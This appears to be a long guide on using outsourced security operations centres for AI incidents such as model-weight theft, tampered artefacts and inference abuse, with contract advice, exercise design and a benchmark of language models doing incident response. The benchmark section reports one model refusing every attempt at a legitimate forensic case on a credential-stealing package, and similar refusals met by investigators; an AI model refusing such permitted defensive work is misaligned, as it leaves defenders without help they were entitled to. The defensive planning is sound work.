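TechTarget's *Pros and cons of an outsourced SOC vs. in-house SOC* describes the most basic service as one where the provider analyses alerts, discards the harmless ones and reports the rest to the customer, who does everything after that. In managed detection and response, the provider also investigates in depth and can take some actions itself, such as disconnecting a laptop or disabling an account. Sellers use these names loosely, so a buyer should ask exactly which actions an analyst can take at night.

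The difference matters most during a fast theft. Suppose a thief is copying a 1 TB model over a 1 Gbit/s connection, which carries 7.5 GB a minute. The times below are illustrative.

| Step | Monitoring only | Managed detection and response |
|---|---|---|
| Logs arrive and trigger a rule | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| The alert waits for an analyst | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| The analyst checks it | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
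| The analyst reaches the customer's engineer | 10 minutes | Happens afterwards |
| Someone cuts the connection | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Total time | 60 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Data lost | 450 GB | 240 GB |

Both totals are above 100 GB, the point at which a model of this size counts as stolen under RAND's rule of thumb. If the customer's own network cut the connection automatically when the rule triggered, the thief would get less than 40 GB. A developer with valuable weights therefore needs an automatic block as well as a good provider. The analysts can then work on finding out who was behind the transfer.

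### What the provider can see and what it cannot judge

A provider can only analyse the logs it receives. The NCSC's *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)* recommends using attack trees to choose those logs. An attack tree is a diagram that starts from an attacker's goal and branches into the ways of reaching it. If the goal is to copy a model, the branches might include taking it from the main weights store, a forgotten backup or the memory of a server that runs it. The provider needs logs for each of these routes to be able to monitor them all.

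| Incident | What the provider normally sees | What it usually cannot judge | Who can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight leak | A large outbound transfer or an unusual login | Whether the file is a checkpoint, and whether anyone approved the copy | Machine-learning engineers |
| Artefact with malicious code | A new process, a strange connection or a file with a known bad hash | Which models and datasets came from the affected machines | Machine-learning engineers |
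| Model with altered behaviour | Often nothing, unless the attacker also broke into a system | Whether a drop in evaluation scores means tampering, a bug or a planned change | Machine-learning engineers |
| Stolen API key | The key on a public website, or use from a new address | Whether a thief or the customer's new software is sending the requests | Trust and safety, with the key's owner |
| Distillation campaign | Heavy traffic that otherwise looks normal | Which accounts belong together, and what the prompts are for | Trust and safety |

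Outsourced providers rarely receive prompts, clusters of linked accounts or evaluation results. Legal 500 warns that system logs and file-integrity checks are little help when a language model compromise leaves no reliable forensic record. This warning applies well to distillation and poisoned training data, but less to a stolen checkpoint or a malicious package.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends connecting AI monitoring to the SIEM and comparing it with network and login records. The customer could send a count of safety-filter alerts per account, or a signal that the hash of the production model has changed, rather than every prompt. Each signal needs a plain instruction that an analyst can follow without understanding how the model works, such as "if the hash changes and there is no release ticket, phone the machine-learning engineer on call".

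### Who does what

The Coalition for Secure AI assigns model providers responsibility for the model's robustness, its safety training and the servers that run it. It assigns organisations that use the model responsibility for controlling prompts, filtering, monitoring compliance and detecting incidents. So a bank that runs its assistant on a vendor's model should not assume the vendor will notice an attack on the bank's application.

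The coalition also has a responsibility matrix for SOCs, in which SOC staff put playbook steps into practice and product managers have the final say on how playbooks rate severity. It has no columns for machine-learning engineers, trust and safety staff or an outside provider. An organisation could start from this division and adapt it:

| Task | Customer's security team | Machine-learning engineers | Trust and safety team | Provider |
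|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rules | Approves and tests them | List the important stores, models and routine transfers | Defines signs of account abuse | Writes and runs them |
| First check of an alert | Takes the call and decides whether to declare an incident | Answer questions about files and training jobs | Answers questions about accounts | Checks the alert and records its reasoning |
| Weight leak | Directs the response and removes the intruder | Identify the files and estimate how much left | Watches the live service for new attacks | Traces the intruder and isolates agreed machines |
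| Compromised artefact | Replaces credentials | Trace descendants, rebuild and test | Looks for harm in users' complaints | Searches every monitored machine for the file |
| Inference abuse | Investigates stolen credentials | Supply model logs and apply new limits | Links accounts, recommends bans and handles appeals | Looks for the same addresses in network and login logs |
| Evidence | Keeps the master record | Save checkpoints and training records | Saves prompts and account records | Preserves its logs and analysts' notes |
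| Reports to authorities | Gathers the facts for the legal team | Check technical claims | Checks claims about users | Supplies times and evidence |

In a small company, one person may cover several of these columns and will need a deputy. The incident commander should be the customer's own employee, because the provider cannot judge whether taking a product offline would do more harm than leaving it running.

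### One handover, step by step

Suppose a developer keeps an unreleased 1 TB model in a weights store. If more than 20 GB leaves the store within ten minutes without an approved transfer, a rule triggers and the network blocks the connection. The rule triggers at 02:10 on a Sunday.

"Large outbound transfer" would tell the analyst too little. The alert should include:

- the instruction to treat this as an S1 incident until the customer lowers the level
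- the size of a full copy, with a warning that a compressed one could be under 150 GB
- the approved transfers for that night and the accounts that normally read the store
- whether the automatic block worked
- the actions the analyst may take, and the telephone numbers.

The alert need not name the model or describe its abilities. The analyst only has to know that the file is extremely valuable.

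The analyst first checks whether data is still leaving, then which account and machine sent it, where it went, whether the account has read the store before, and whether other machines are contacting the same address. The analyst has ten minutes for this and then makes the call, even if some answers are missing.

The analyst first calls the security engineer on call. If nobody answers within five minutes, the analyst calls the engineer's deputy, then the incident commander. The security engineer brings in a machine-learning engineer to identify the file. If the suspicious account belongs to someone on the call list, the analyst skips that person. The analyst should phone, because an intruder may be reading the company's email or chat. Both sides need a way to check who is calling, or an attacker could pose as the customer and ask the provider to reconnect a machine.

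What the analyst may do without permission follows the same principle as the on-call engineer's authority: few people affected, and easy to undo.

| The analyst may | The analyst must leave to the customer |
|---|---|
| Block the destination address for the affected machine | Isolating servers that answer customers' requests |
| Disconnect that machine and leave it running | Restarting, wiping or repairing it |
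| Suspend the staff account involved, unless it is on the critical list | Changing encryption or signing keys |
| Copy the relevant logs | Opening or copying the weights |
| Search other machines for the same activity | Questioning the account's owner |

A written note follows the call. In this case, it might read: "At 02:10 UTC, a build server sent 21 GB from the weights store to an unknown address. The automatic block worked. We disconnected the server at 02:19 and left it running. Its account had logged in from a new country at 01:40. We have not yet checked other machines." The last sentence is important because the engineer might otherwise assume that someone had checked them.

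The provider remains in charge of the alert until a named engineer accepts it. The engineer should then confirm or lift the isolation within an hour, so that an emergency measure does not become permanent by default. Nelson and colleagues suggest choosing containment measures partly by how long they should last, from a workaround that staff must remove within hours to a permanent solution.

The customer and provider should test the whole alert chain at night and at weekends, because even a good rule is useless if the alert never reaches the on-call team, as happened at Hugging Face.

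### What the contract should say

Nelson and colleagues want the contract to define each side's responsibilities, how the two sides share information and coordinate, and what authority the provider has to act. They also say the response team should know this division of work. The playbook should include a one-page summary of the contract, because responders will not have time to read the full agreement during an incident.

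A customer needs similar rights against the company that supplies its model.

| Subject | Agree with the SOC provider | Agree with the model vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Log retention | How long it keeps each type of log in its original form | How long it keeps prompts, outputs and access records, and how to stop their deletion |
| Forensic cooperation | Access to raw logs, analysts' notes and a named expert | Records of who used which model version, and a deadline for answering investigators |
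| Response times | Separate limits for opening an alert, calling and isolating a machine | A contact available at all hours and a limit for revoking a stolen key |
| Duty to notify | Suspected incidents at the customer or at the provider itself | Suspected theft or tampering that affects the model the customer uses |
| Exercises | A set number each year, including some at night | At least a regular test of the emergency contact |
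| End of the contract | Return the logs, delete copies and remove all access | Return or delete prompts and fine-tuning data |

Retention periods can vary with the size and value of the logs. If a weights store produces 100,000 entries a day at 1 KB each, a year of them takes up less than 40 GB, so a developer can keep several years' worth. Ten million model exchanges a day at 8 KB each would take up about 29 TB a year and contain much more private information, so many organisations will want to delete them sooner.

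Response times need careful wording. A promise to "respond within 15 minutes" may mean only that an analyst opens the alert, and the 15 minutes may start when the alert appears rather than when the transfer begins. The customer should ask for the total time from the first suspicious log entry to the call. The deadline for notifying the customer must also leave the customer enough time to meet its own legal deadlines.

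Nelson and colleagues note that responders may not follow formal chain-of-custody procedures, which record everyone who handles a piece of evidence, in every incident. The contract should require these procedures from the start for weight thefts and large distillation campaigns, because these incidents are much more likely to lead to a lawsuit than a routine malware infection.

Legal 500 recommends checking whether contracts with AI vendors cover model integrity, supply chain compromises and cooperation when an incident affects shared AI resources. A small customer may be unable to change a vendor's standard terms, but it can depend less on the vendor's logs by sending requests through its own gateway, which records the prompt, the answer and the model version. Nelson and colleagues give high priority to learning from exercises, including those with suppliers, so the contract should require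 the provider to take part in exercises without charging extra for each one.

### The provider as a security risk

A provider that can isolate a customer's machines has powers an attacker would want. Its monitoring software may run with administrator rights on thousands of machines, and one break-in at the provider could expose many customers. Nelson and colleagues warn about malicious insiders at the provider as well as attacks on it. They suggest non-disclosure agreements and contract clauses to deter leaks, but these will not stop an attacker who has already taken over an analyst's account.

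Technical limits offer better protection. Analysts need the logs showing who read the weights, but they do not need access to the weights themselves. The customer can give each analyst a separate account, grant extra access only while a case is open, and send a record of the provider's actions to a store that the provider cannot edit. Nelson and colleagues give high priority to monitoring outside providers, including their maintenance of the customer's systems.

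Prompts may contain medical details, unpublished code or a company's plans, and sending them all to the provider creates a second place from which someone could steal them. By default, the provider could receive only the time, account, model version and number of tokens for each prompt. An analyst who needs the text of particular prompts for a case could request it, with approval from the trust and safety team.

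The customer should also ask what the provider's AI tools do with its data. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Best practices for setting up a SOC (ITSAP.00.500)* lists a provider's use of AI tools and its dependence on other companies among the things to check before signing. If the provider analyses alerts with a commercial model, an AI developer's confidential prompts could end up on a rival's servers, which can be a commercial problem as well as a privacy one.

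The provider may want to use what it learns from one customer to protect others, so the contract should specify what the provider can share and how thoroughly it must remove identifying details. Sharing a distiller's network addresses could help other AI companies, but where a customer stores its model weights should stay private.

The customer also needs a plan for a breach at the provider. The customer should be able to revoke all the provider's access in one step, then monitor its most important logs itself until it can trust the provider again.

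### Outsource, or keep AI incidents in house?

Cost is the most obvious reason to outsource. Staffing one analyst's seat around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five people if each works about 1,700 hours after holidays and sickness. A provider can spread that cost over many customers.

An outsourced provider can also spot attacks that no single customer would recognise. Nelson and colleagues point out that a provider can correlate events across its customers and may use an incident at one to prevent similar incidents at others. If a malicious package like torchtriton starts sending out files at three companies, a provider that serves all three has a better chance of noticing that the incidents are related.

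In-house staff know what normal activity looks like, so they can tell a planned checkpoint transfer from a theft, and they can ask the engineer who started it. They are also better placed to investigate inference abuse, because most of the evidence is in prompts and account records that the organisation may not want to share. An ordinary SOC may lack machine-learning forensics skills, and Legal 500 recommends hiring people who have them or keeping a specialist firm on retainer.

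Familiarity can also lead staff to dismiss a real warning, as OpenAI's on-call staff did with the network scanning in June 2026. An outside analyst might have been less willing to let the scanning continue, but one who didn't know about the evaluations might have raised so many false alarms that staff began to ignore them.

Evidence about which arrangement works better is thin, and much of the advice comes from companies with something to sell. *SOC Models*, published by the security software company Splunk, reports first-hand experience of every model working very well and very poorly. It describes one organisation that began with its own SOC and added a provider for round-the-clock cover and detection expertise, and another that began with a provider and brought work in house when staff became easier to find. Buyers can compare such advice with MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity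 Operations Center* (2022), a practical guide for SOC operators from a US non-profit that says it has no commercial conflicts of interest. The NCSC says that no single kind of SOC suits everyone.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security describes a mixed approach in which the organisation handles monitoring and incident response in house and outsources specialised work such as malware analysis. For AI incidents, many organisations would do better with nearly the opposite, where a provider watches logins, networks and machines at all hours and the organisation's own staff judge what happened to its models and accounts. A company that only uses a vendor's chatbot could outsource almost everything except the final decisions. A developer with weights that a foreign state might want to steal has good reason to monitor the weights store with its own staff and use the provider for its ordinary office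 systems.

### How well do AI agents do SOC work?

An AI agent may now do some of the outside analyst's work. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on ten cloud machines that the researchers had set up and attacked. For each machine, the models received a frozen copy of the disk, a security product's alerts and the results of routine scans. They had to work out what had happened and write a plan to repair the damage.

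Only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions could trigger alerts. The model had to search the disk to find the rest. Security experts wrote 280 checkpoints for the ten machines. At each checkpoint, a model could earn up to three points for detection (discovery, evidence and cause) and up to two for a correct and complete repair plan.

| Model | Detection | Repair plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, on nine machines | 79.0% | 65.7% |
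| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.4% | 32.9% |

Claude Opus 4.7 leads only if one machine is left out, because the model refused every attempt at that case, which involved a malicious software package that stole credentials and spread itself. Counting the refusals as zero would lower its scores to about 71% and 59% and put seven other models ahead of it on detection. A customer whose provider relied on this model would have received no report on a compromised dependency, one of the incidents for which an AI company most needs help. Hugging Face's investigators met similar refusals.

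No model found and fixed everything on any of the machines. The models did well at following alerts but often missed persistence mechanisms, the hidden changes that let an intruder return after a restart or a clean-up. On average, they scored 75.4% for detecting malicious files, processes and network addresses, but 58.8% for persistence mechanisms. They did much better than a conventional disk scanner, which scored 43.6% and 2.1% respectively, but this comparison does not show whether they match a human analyst.

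The repair plans tended to stop after the obvious first step. A model might recommend deleting a malicious file but not replacing the stolen passwords or checking that the service still worked. Wang and colleagues then gave some of the models a written routine based on professional responders' methods, with no answers for the test machines. GPT-5.4's planning score on one machine rose from 26% to 83%. But GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on one machine and 11 on another, probably because it stopped searching when it reached the end of the routine. Playbooks for AI agents should include an instruction to keep looking for signs that the playbook does not list.

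Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. The team used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as judges, and their marks on a sample closely matched a human expert's (a correlation of 0.96). This makes favouritism in the marking less likely, though the researchers still chose the attacks and the checkpoints.

The test covered ordinary intrusions on single machines and did not include weight theft, poisoned models or inference abuse. The models worked from a frozen disk, so none had to decide whether to disconnect a live service or whom to alert. Newer models may score higher, as each Claude Opus release in the test did, but they will still need the customer's list of approved transfers to recognise weight theft.

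For now, an AI agent seems most useful for gathering evidence and drafting the handover note. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises human analysts to validate AI findings and oversee response decisions. A contract can require a named analyst to check the evidence before the provider closes a serious alert as harmless, because a closed alert may never be reviewed again.

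## How is an exercise designed and run?

An exercise is a rehearsal of an incident. For a weight theft, it can show whether the alert reaches the provider's analyst, whether the analyst phones the right engineer, and whether that engineer knows what to do next. No single kind of exercise tests all three of these.

### Four kinds of exercise

| Kind | What happens | What it can reveal | What it misses |
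|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | People talk through a scenario and touch no live systems | Two managers who each think they have the final say, or a deadline nobody knew about | Whether the alert works, and how long each step takes |
| Technical drill | A team carries out one task, such as revoking a key | Missing permissions, wrong commands and slow tools | Whether staff would recognise when to do it |
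| Functional exercise | People do their jobs in a simulated setting, while exercise staff play everyone outside | Delays and misunderstandings between teams | How people act when they expect nothing |
| Unannounced live test | Testers imitate an attack on real systems without telling the defenders | Whether anyone notices, and who acts first | Often the later decisions, because the test may have to stop before outsiders get involved |

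*Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006; NIST Special Publication 800-84) defines the tabletop and the functional exercise in roughly this way. It reserves "test" for checks on equipment, such as cutting the power to a server, and acknowledges that others use these terms differently. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), groups drills with functional exercises because in both, people respond to the scenario with real actions, such as sending messages or moving equipment.

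Grance and colleagues advise organisations to train staff before a tabletop exercise and to hold a tabletop before a functional exercise. A tabletop usually lasts two to eight hours and takes at least a month to plan. A functional exercise can last several days, and planning starts three to six months ahead.

Simpler exercises, such as tabletops, can't replace unannounced ones. In the Stevens study, a junior technician kept overlooking the alert. A tabletop would not have revealed this, because the facilitator would have started by telling participants about the alert.

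### Live tests in European finance

The EU's DORA requires some financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, an unannounced live test in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target the firm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure in detail. The firms covered include the most important banks, as well as payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the two previous years, though authorities can exempt a firm whose risks don't justify a test.

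A small control team at the firm runs the test. Outside specialists study who might attack the firm, and the head of the control team picks at least three scenarios from their proposals. The testers then attack live systems for at least 12 weeks. The control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, if they get stuck. The defenders, including staff at an outsourced SOC, don't know about the test until it is over. Within ten weeks of the end, testers and defenders replay the attack together. They also hold a joint session, called purple teaming, on the weaknesses they found and anything the testers ran out of time to try.

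The regulation mirrors an older European Central Bank scheme. Firms can use the ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025) as a handbook for these tests. The framework's latest version also makes purple teaming mandatory, according to JD Supra's *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS*.

Most AI developers fall outside these rules, but a company that supplies several banks could be included in a pooled test, where at least one scenario must include the shared supplier's systems. A bank can also choose one speculative scenario that is not based on current intelligence, which could be the theft or poisoning of a model.

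A full test can take about a year. A firm has up to six months to submit its scope, followed by about four weeks of research, 12 weeks of attack and up to ten weeks before the replay. An AI company without the budget for this can still use the leg-up. It could give testers a contractor's login on the first day and find out within one evening whether anyone notices them reading a weights store.

### The CISA exercises of 2024

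The main public precedents for AI are two tabletop exercises led by CISA. The first ran for four hours on 13 June 2024 at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. CISA called it the federal government's first tabletop with the private sector on AI security incidents. More than 50 people took part, from companies such as OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Scale AI, several AI security vendors, and agencies including the FBI and the NSA.

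The players worked through a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. CISA did not disclose the details at the time, which is standard practice according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), but it later posted the first scenario online. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency wanted to learn how companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages, where company and government response plans fall short, and what each side needs from the other and can share.

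Scale AI hosted the second exercise in San Francisco, according to the blog post *CISA and JCDC Host AI Cybersecurity Tabletop Exercise* (2025). This time AI companies and critical infrastructure firms that were adopting AI tried out a draft of CISA's collaboration playbook. About 150 specialists took part across the two exercises, so the second was probably about twice as large as the first. CISA says the scenarios helped refine the playbook, but its announcement lists no specific changes, and outsiders therefore can't tell whether the participants found serious faults in the draft or made only minor edits.

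In *Thoughts*, Joseph Lucas praised the first exercise and wanted more, but thought "information sharing" was too broad a problem to work on. A group like this one includes customers, suppliers and competitors, and even two government departments may have very different powers and priorities. Lucas suspected that channels for sharing already exist and that organisations stay silent because the risk of speaking outweighs the benefit. He suggested starting from what each party lacks.

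CISA's own list of objectives supports his criticism, since three of the four mention information sharing. In a narrower exercise, the players might work out whether a cloud host would give a model developer its storage logs within two hours of a suspected theft, and which lawyer would have to agree. They could then find a specific obstacle and remove it.

Lucas also doubted that AI security incidents differ much from ordinary ones, and he expected existing procedures in each field to adapt. His view seems right for a malicious software package but less so for a poisoned model or a distillation campaign.

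There are few other public examples. FS-ISAC (2024), which shares security information among financial firms, invited members to a half-day exercise that October on an attacker who uses deepfakes and trading algorithms to undermine confidence in the financial sector. The attacker in that scenario uses AI but does not attack a model. Detailed accounts of exercises that governments or AI laboratories ran in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and there appears to be no public account of an AI exercise with an outsourced SOC. The general guidance does not cover outsourced SOCs either, because Grance and colleagues wrote only for exercises within a single organisation.

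### From objective to debrief

The designers begin with an objective that the players could fail to meet, such as "the provider's analyst phones an engineer within ten minutes of the alert". An observer can check this, unlike a vague objective such as "improve coordination with the provider". The designers can also use it to work out which parts of the exercise they need to make realistic.

The scope sets which part of the playbook the exercise covers, who takes part and which systems are off limits. Grance and colleagues recommend holding separate tabletops for executives and operational staff first, because the two groups make different decisions, and then a joint one. If the SOC is outsourced, the joint session should include an analyst who works night shifts as well as the provider's account manager.

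A scenario can be a few sentences long. Grance and colleagues warn that players who receive a long one tend to pick it apart instead of responding to it. Someone who knows the systems should still check the details, since machine-learning engineers will stop taking an exercise seriously if it includes something impossible, such as a 1 TB file leaving over an office connection in four seconds.

The designers next write the injects and arrange them in a master scenario events list, which the players never see. The list gives each inject's time, recipient, apparent sender, channel (such as phone or email) and exact wording, as well as what the players should do in response. It should contain enough injects to keep the players occupied without overwhelming them. A tracking form shows when each inject actually went out.

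A tabletop needs only a facilitator and someone to take notes. A functional exercise needs a larger staff:

- the exercise director, who is responsible for the whole event
- controllers, who send the injects and keep the exercise on schedule
- simulators, who play people outside the exercise
- data collectors, who record what the players do and when.

HSEEP's *Exercise Plan* (2020), a template from the US Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program, puts the simulators in a group supervised by controllers. The simulators may play reporters or relatives of victims, and they follow instructions in the events list so that they don't invent facts that contradict the scenario. When a company runs an exercise with an outsourced SOC, it also needs a data collector at the provider to record the provider's side of phone calls.

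The director also needs rules for when to stop. Grance and colleagues let the director end the exercise when time is up, the players have met every objective, or the injects run out. A real emergency ends the exercise immediately. In a live test, it is sensible to let any participant who sees a danger to people or customers stop the test without first finding the director.

The debrief follows immediately, before people forget what happened or revise their account of it. The director asks what went well, where people need more training and what in the playbook should change, then collects everyone's notes for the after-action report. If the exercise ends at one in the morning, a 20-minute debrief is enough, and the full discussion can wait until Monday.

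### A Friday-night weight theft

This invented exercise reuses the developer, the 1 TB model and the outsourced SOC from the Sunday-night handover, along with the alert and automatic block for unapproved transfers above 20 GB in ten minutes. Its three objectives are for the provider to phone the customer in time, for the responders to find a second transfer, and for nobody to send an unapproved statement outside the company.

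Engineers first create a 150 GB dummy file, about the size of a heavily compressed copy of the model. They fill it with random bytes because a file of zeros could shrink to almost nothing if compressed on the way out. They put the file in a separate store with the same label and alert rules as the real one. The accounts used in the exercise cannot open the real weights, and the dummy file is copied out to storage the company owns.

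For the first hour, the provider's analysts and almost all of the customer's on-call staff believe the incident is real. The director then tells everyone that the incident is simulated, and the rest runs as an ordinary functional exercise.

| Time | Inject | Expected action |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | A build server starts sending the dummy file at 1 Gbit/s | The network blocks the transfer after about three minutes, when roughly 21 GB has left |
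| 22:03 | The alert reaches the provider | The analyst checks the source and destination, disconnects the server, leaves it running, and phones the customer by 22:13 |
| 22:13 | The security engineer on call lets the phone ring, at the director's request | The analyst phones the engineer's deputy by 22:18, and the deputy brings in the incident commander and a machine-learning engineer |
| 22:30 | A second server starts sending the rest of the file at 200 Mbit/s, too slowly to trigger the rule | The analyst finds it while searching other machines, disconnects it and tells the deputy |
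| 23:00 | The director phones both companies and announces the exercise | Players carry on, and begin every call and message with the word "exercise" |
| 23:10 | An email from a "researcher" links to a page on a closed test site, where a seller offers a sample of the model | Engineers save the page, get the legal team's approval, and open the sample on an isolated machine |
| 23:35 | A simulator playing a journalist phones the communications team and says the story will run at 00:15 | The team notes the caller's name, question and deadline, guesses at nothing, and agrees a reply with the legal team |
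| 23:50 | An executive asks the commander to lower the severity because "only part of the file" left | The commander gets the total from the engineers before deciding |
| 00:10 | The legal team receives a list of what the company learned and when | The team drafts the reports that would be due and hands them to a controller |
| 00:45 | The director ends the exercise | Everyone joins a short debrief while engineers restore the systems |

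If the automatic block fails, the whole file will have been transferred out by 22:20. The controllers should then cancel the second transfer and continue the exercise from that point, since it will already have exposed a serious fault.

The second transfer runs at 200 Mbit/s, or 1.5 GB a minute, so the severity level depends on how soon someone stops it. The total passes RAND's 100 GB threshold for a stolen model at about 23:23, and the last of the file leaves at 23:56. If the analyst stops the transfer at 22:50, the total is only about 51 GB, and the executive who wants a lower severity level may have a reasonable case. If nobody stops it before 23:23, the level should stay at S1.

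The sample is a decoy that the designers make by converting an old open-weight model to a different precision, so that its hash matches nothing. Engineers who compare it with the company's stored fingerprints should find no resemblance to the missing model. They could still tell the journalist that the leak is genuine before the comparison is complete, or relax once the sample turns out to be fake, even though the company still has an unexplained transfer to deal with.

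Players will do things the designers did not expect. The analyst may disconnect the second server within a minute, or the communications team may not answer the phone. The controllers can keep two or three spare injects ready, such as an email from a customer who has heard the rumour, and drop planned ones if players fall behind.

### Shorter exercises for tampering and abuse

Testing for the other two playbooks can start with a tabletop exercise of about two hours, with one of the provider's analysts in the room. The facilitator reads out each inject and asks who would act, how, and on whose authority.

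| Minute | Tampered artefact | Expected action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hash of the production model has changed, and there is no release ticket | The analyst phones the machine-learning engineer, who blocks the new file by its hash and keeps a read-only copy |
| 20 | The inventory lists two adapters and a practice dataset made from the altered model | Engineers look for everything derived from those as well, and withdraw what is in use |
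| 45 | Logs show that an intruder could edit the training data from 10 June, and the newest backup dates from July | The team rejects the July backup and names the person who can approve an alternative |
| 70 | A product manager brings a clean scan and asks to relaunch tonight | The commander explains what the scan could have missed and sets conditions for a staged release |

The abuse exercise depends more on the trust and safety team, and the provider's analyst has less to do until the last inject.

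| Minute | Inference abuse campaign | Expected action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Forty accounts are sending the same unusual instruction | The trust and safety team saves the prompts and looks for other links between the accounts |
| 20 | Payment records lead to another 1,600 accounts, 300 of them at one university | The team asks for a second kind of evidence before banning anyone, and leaves the university's accounts open |
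| 45 | One of the original accounts asks how to break into a named hospital | The team stops observing, blocks the account and warns the hospital |
| 70 | The provider finds a customer's API key on a public website, and strangers are using it | Engineers revoke the key, keep the customer's account open and issue a new key |

If the company later turns the abuse scenario into a functional exercise, it should use invented accounts and copied logs, because a player who believes the campaign is real might otherwise suspend hundreds of paying customers. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends exercises in which attackers and defenders practise with prompts, and these could suit the same team.

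### Who should know in advance?

Everyone can know about a tabletop exercise in advance, but an unannounced test is much less useful if the staff being tested find out about it. The European Commission expects security staff who know about a test to be more alert than usual, which would distort the result. Its rules therefore limit knowledge of the test to those who need it, and the control team may include people from outside suppliers.

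Two people at the provider should know about the Friday-night exercise beforehand. One is a manager who can agree to the test on the provider's behalf. The other is a duty supervisor who can stop it during the night and is not on the shift that receives the alert. The supervisor can quietly add an analyst to the rota, because the test will occupy someone who would otherwise be watching other customers' alerts.

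At the customer, the director needs to tell an executive, a lawyer, the head of communications and the engineer who lets the phone ring about the exercise. Any report to a regulator has to go through the lawyer, and any public statement has to go through the head of communications, so they can stop one that is about to go out by mistake. The cloud host's security contact should also know.

Everyone involved can refer to the test by a code name. They should also keep the plan out of shared folders and ticketing systems, where one of the provider's AI tools might find it and mention it when summarising the alert.

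### Preventing a real emergency or a false report

The greatest danger in an unannounced test is that someone who believes the incident is real will act on it outside the company. An analyst might call the police, or the finance team might start preparing a public filing to investors. The director therefore announces the exercise at 23:00, before the lawyers and the communications team have much to do, and should announce it sooner if anyone tries to contact a person outside the customer and the provider. Announcing it this early means the company won't learn how its lawyers behave when they think a theft is real.

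The European rules instead keep the test secret. Staff who detect it may keep escalating, and the control team has to contain the escalation where necessary. This can work if the control team has someone on every escalation route out of the company, but a small AI company may struggle to arrange that at night.

After the announcement, players use a contact list on which the numbers for regulators, police and hosting sites lead to simulators. Draft reports have "EXERCISE" in the title and first line, and nobody types them into a regulator's website, because a false filing could move the company's share price before anyone corrected it.

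Before the exercise, the company's lawyer should write a short note explaining that exfiltrating the dummy file is not a reportable breach because the company authorised it and the file contains nobody's data. The note doesn't cover real incidents discovered during the exercise. If analysts find a real intruder, any legal deadlines start when they normally would under each law.

Staff may also mistake a real attack for part of the exercise. The control team should keep a list of every account, machine, address and file hash it uses, with times, and treat anything not on the list as real. OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let an evaluation's network scanning continue is a warning. When an analyst is told that suspicious activity is "only a test", someone on the control team should check it against the list and stop anything that has gone beyond the plan.

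Technical limits help if people make mistakes. The transfer program can stop automatically at midnight or after 150 GB, and the exercise accounts can expire an hour later. The European Commission similarly requires testers to have kill switches for scope and date. It also lists incomplete restoration among the risks the control team must manage. After this exercise, engineers reconnect both servers, restore any suspended accounts, remove temporary blocks, and delete the dummy file and the sample. The provider has to check that it hasn't passed the exercise's addresses to its other customers as signs of an attacker.

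### Consent from the provider and the cloud host

The contract with the provider should already allow exercises, but a live test needs its own short written agreement. It should specify the machines and accounts involved, what the testers may do, how either side can stop the test, whether the customer may record analysts' calls, and whether a poor result can lead to a financial penalty. The agreement can give an eight-week window instead of a date, so that analysts who hear about the test still won't know which Friday night it will happen.

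The customer cannot consent on behalf of its cloud host, which owns the network and the hardware. If the host's automatic systems detect a large transfer by an unfamiliar account, they might suspend the customer's whole account and take its product offline. The customer should read the host's rules on security testing and get written approval if the rules require it or are unclear. The request should give the account numbers, addresses, times and amount of data, and ask for a contact who will be on call that night. If another company hosts the storage that receives the file, the customer needs to check that company's rules too.

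If a host refuses, the customer can feed made-up log entries into the SIEM to trigger the alert without moving a file. This still tests the analysts, the phone calls and the decisions that follow, but not the automatic block. Engineers can test the block separately with a small file and a temporarily lower limit, if the host's rules allow it.

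## How is an exercise scored, and how is the outsourced centre judged?

After an exercise such as the Friday-night weight theft, the customer and its provider have to agree on how well each of them did. They should choose the measures and write down the expected answers before the exercise starts. Otherwise they will tend to judge each decision by how the exercise ended.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | Can a tabletop exercise measure it? |
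|---|---|---|
| Planted events detected | Events the defenders reported, divided by events planted | No, because the facilitator announces each event |
| Time to each handover | Time from one person's log entry or call to the next person's | No, because a discussion doesn't run at the speed of real work |
| Correctness of the severity level | The level chosen, compared with the one the designers expected from the facts known at that moment | Yes |
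| Quality of the escalation message | Correct facts in the message, counted against a fixed list | Partly, because players can write one but already know they need to |
| Evidence preserved | Items saved intact, divided by items on the designers' list | No, though it can show whether players know what to save |
| False alarms | Harmless events reported as attacks, divided by harmless events planted | No |
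| Corrective actions closed | Actions that passed a retest by their due date, divided by all actions | Yes, over the following months |

Software can make a tabletop exercise easier to score. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes university courses that used the INJECT Exercise Platform, a web application that delivers injects and collects data on each team's communication and decisions. This data can show when a team made a decision, but not how long an analyst would need to find the real alert on a busy night.

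Severity scores should record the direction of each error, since rating an incident too low is usually worse than rating it too high.

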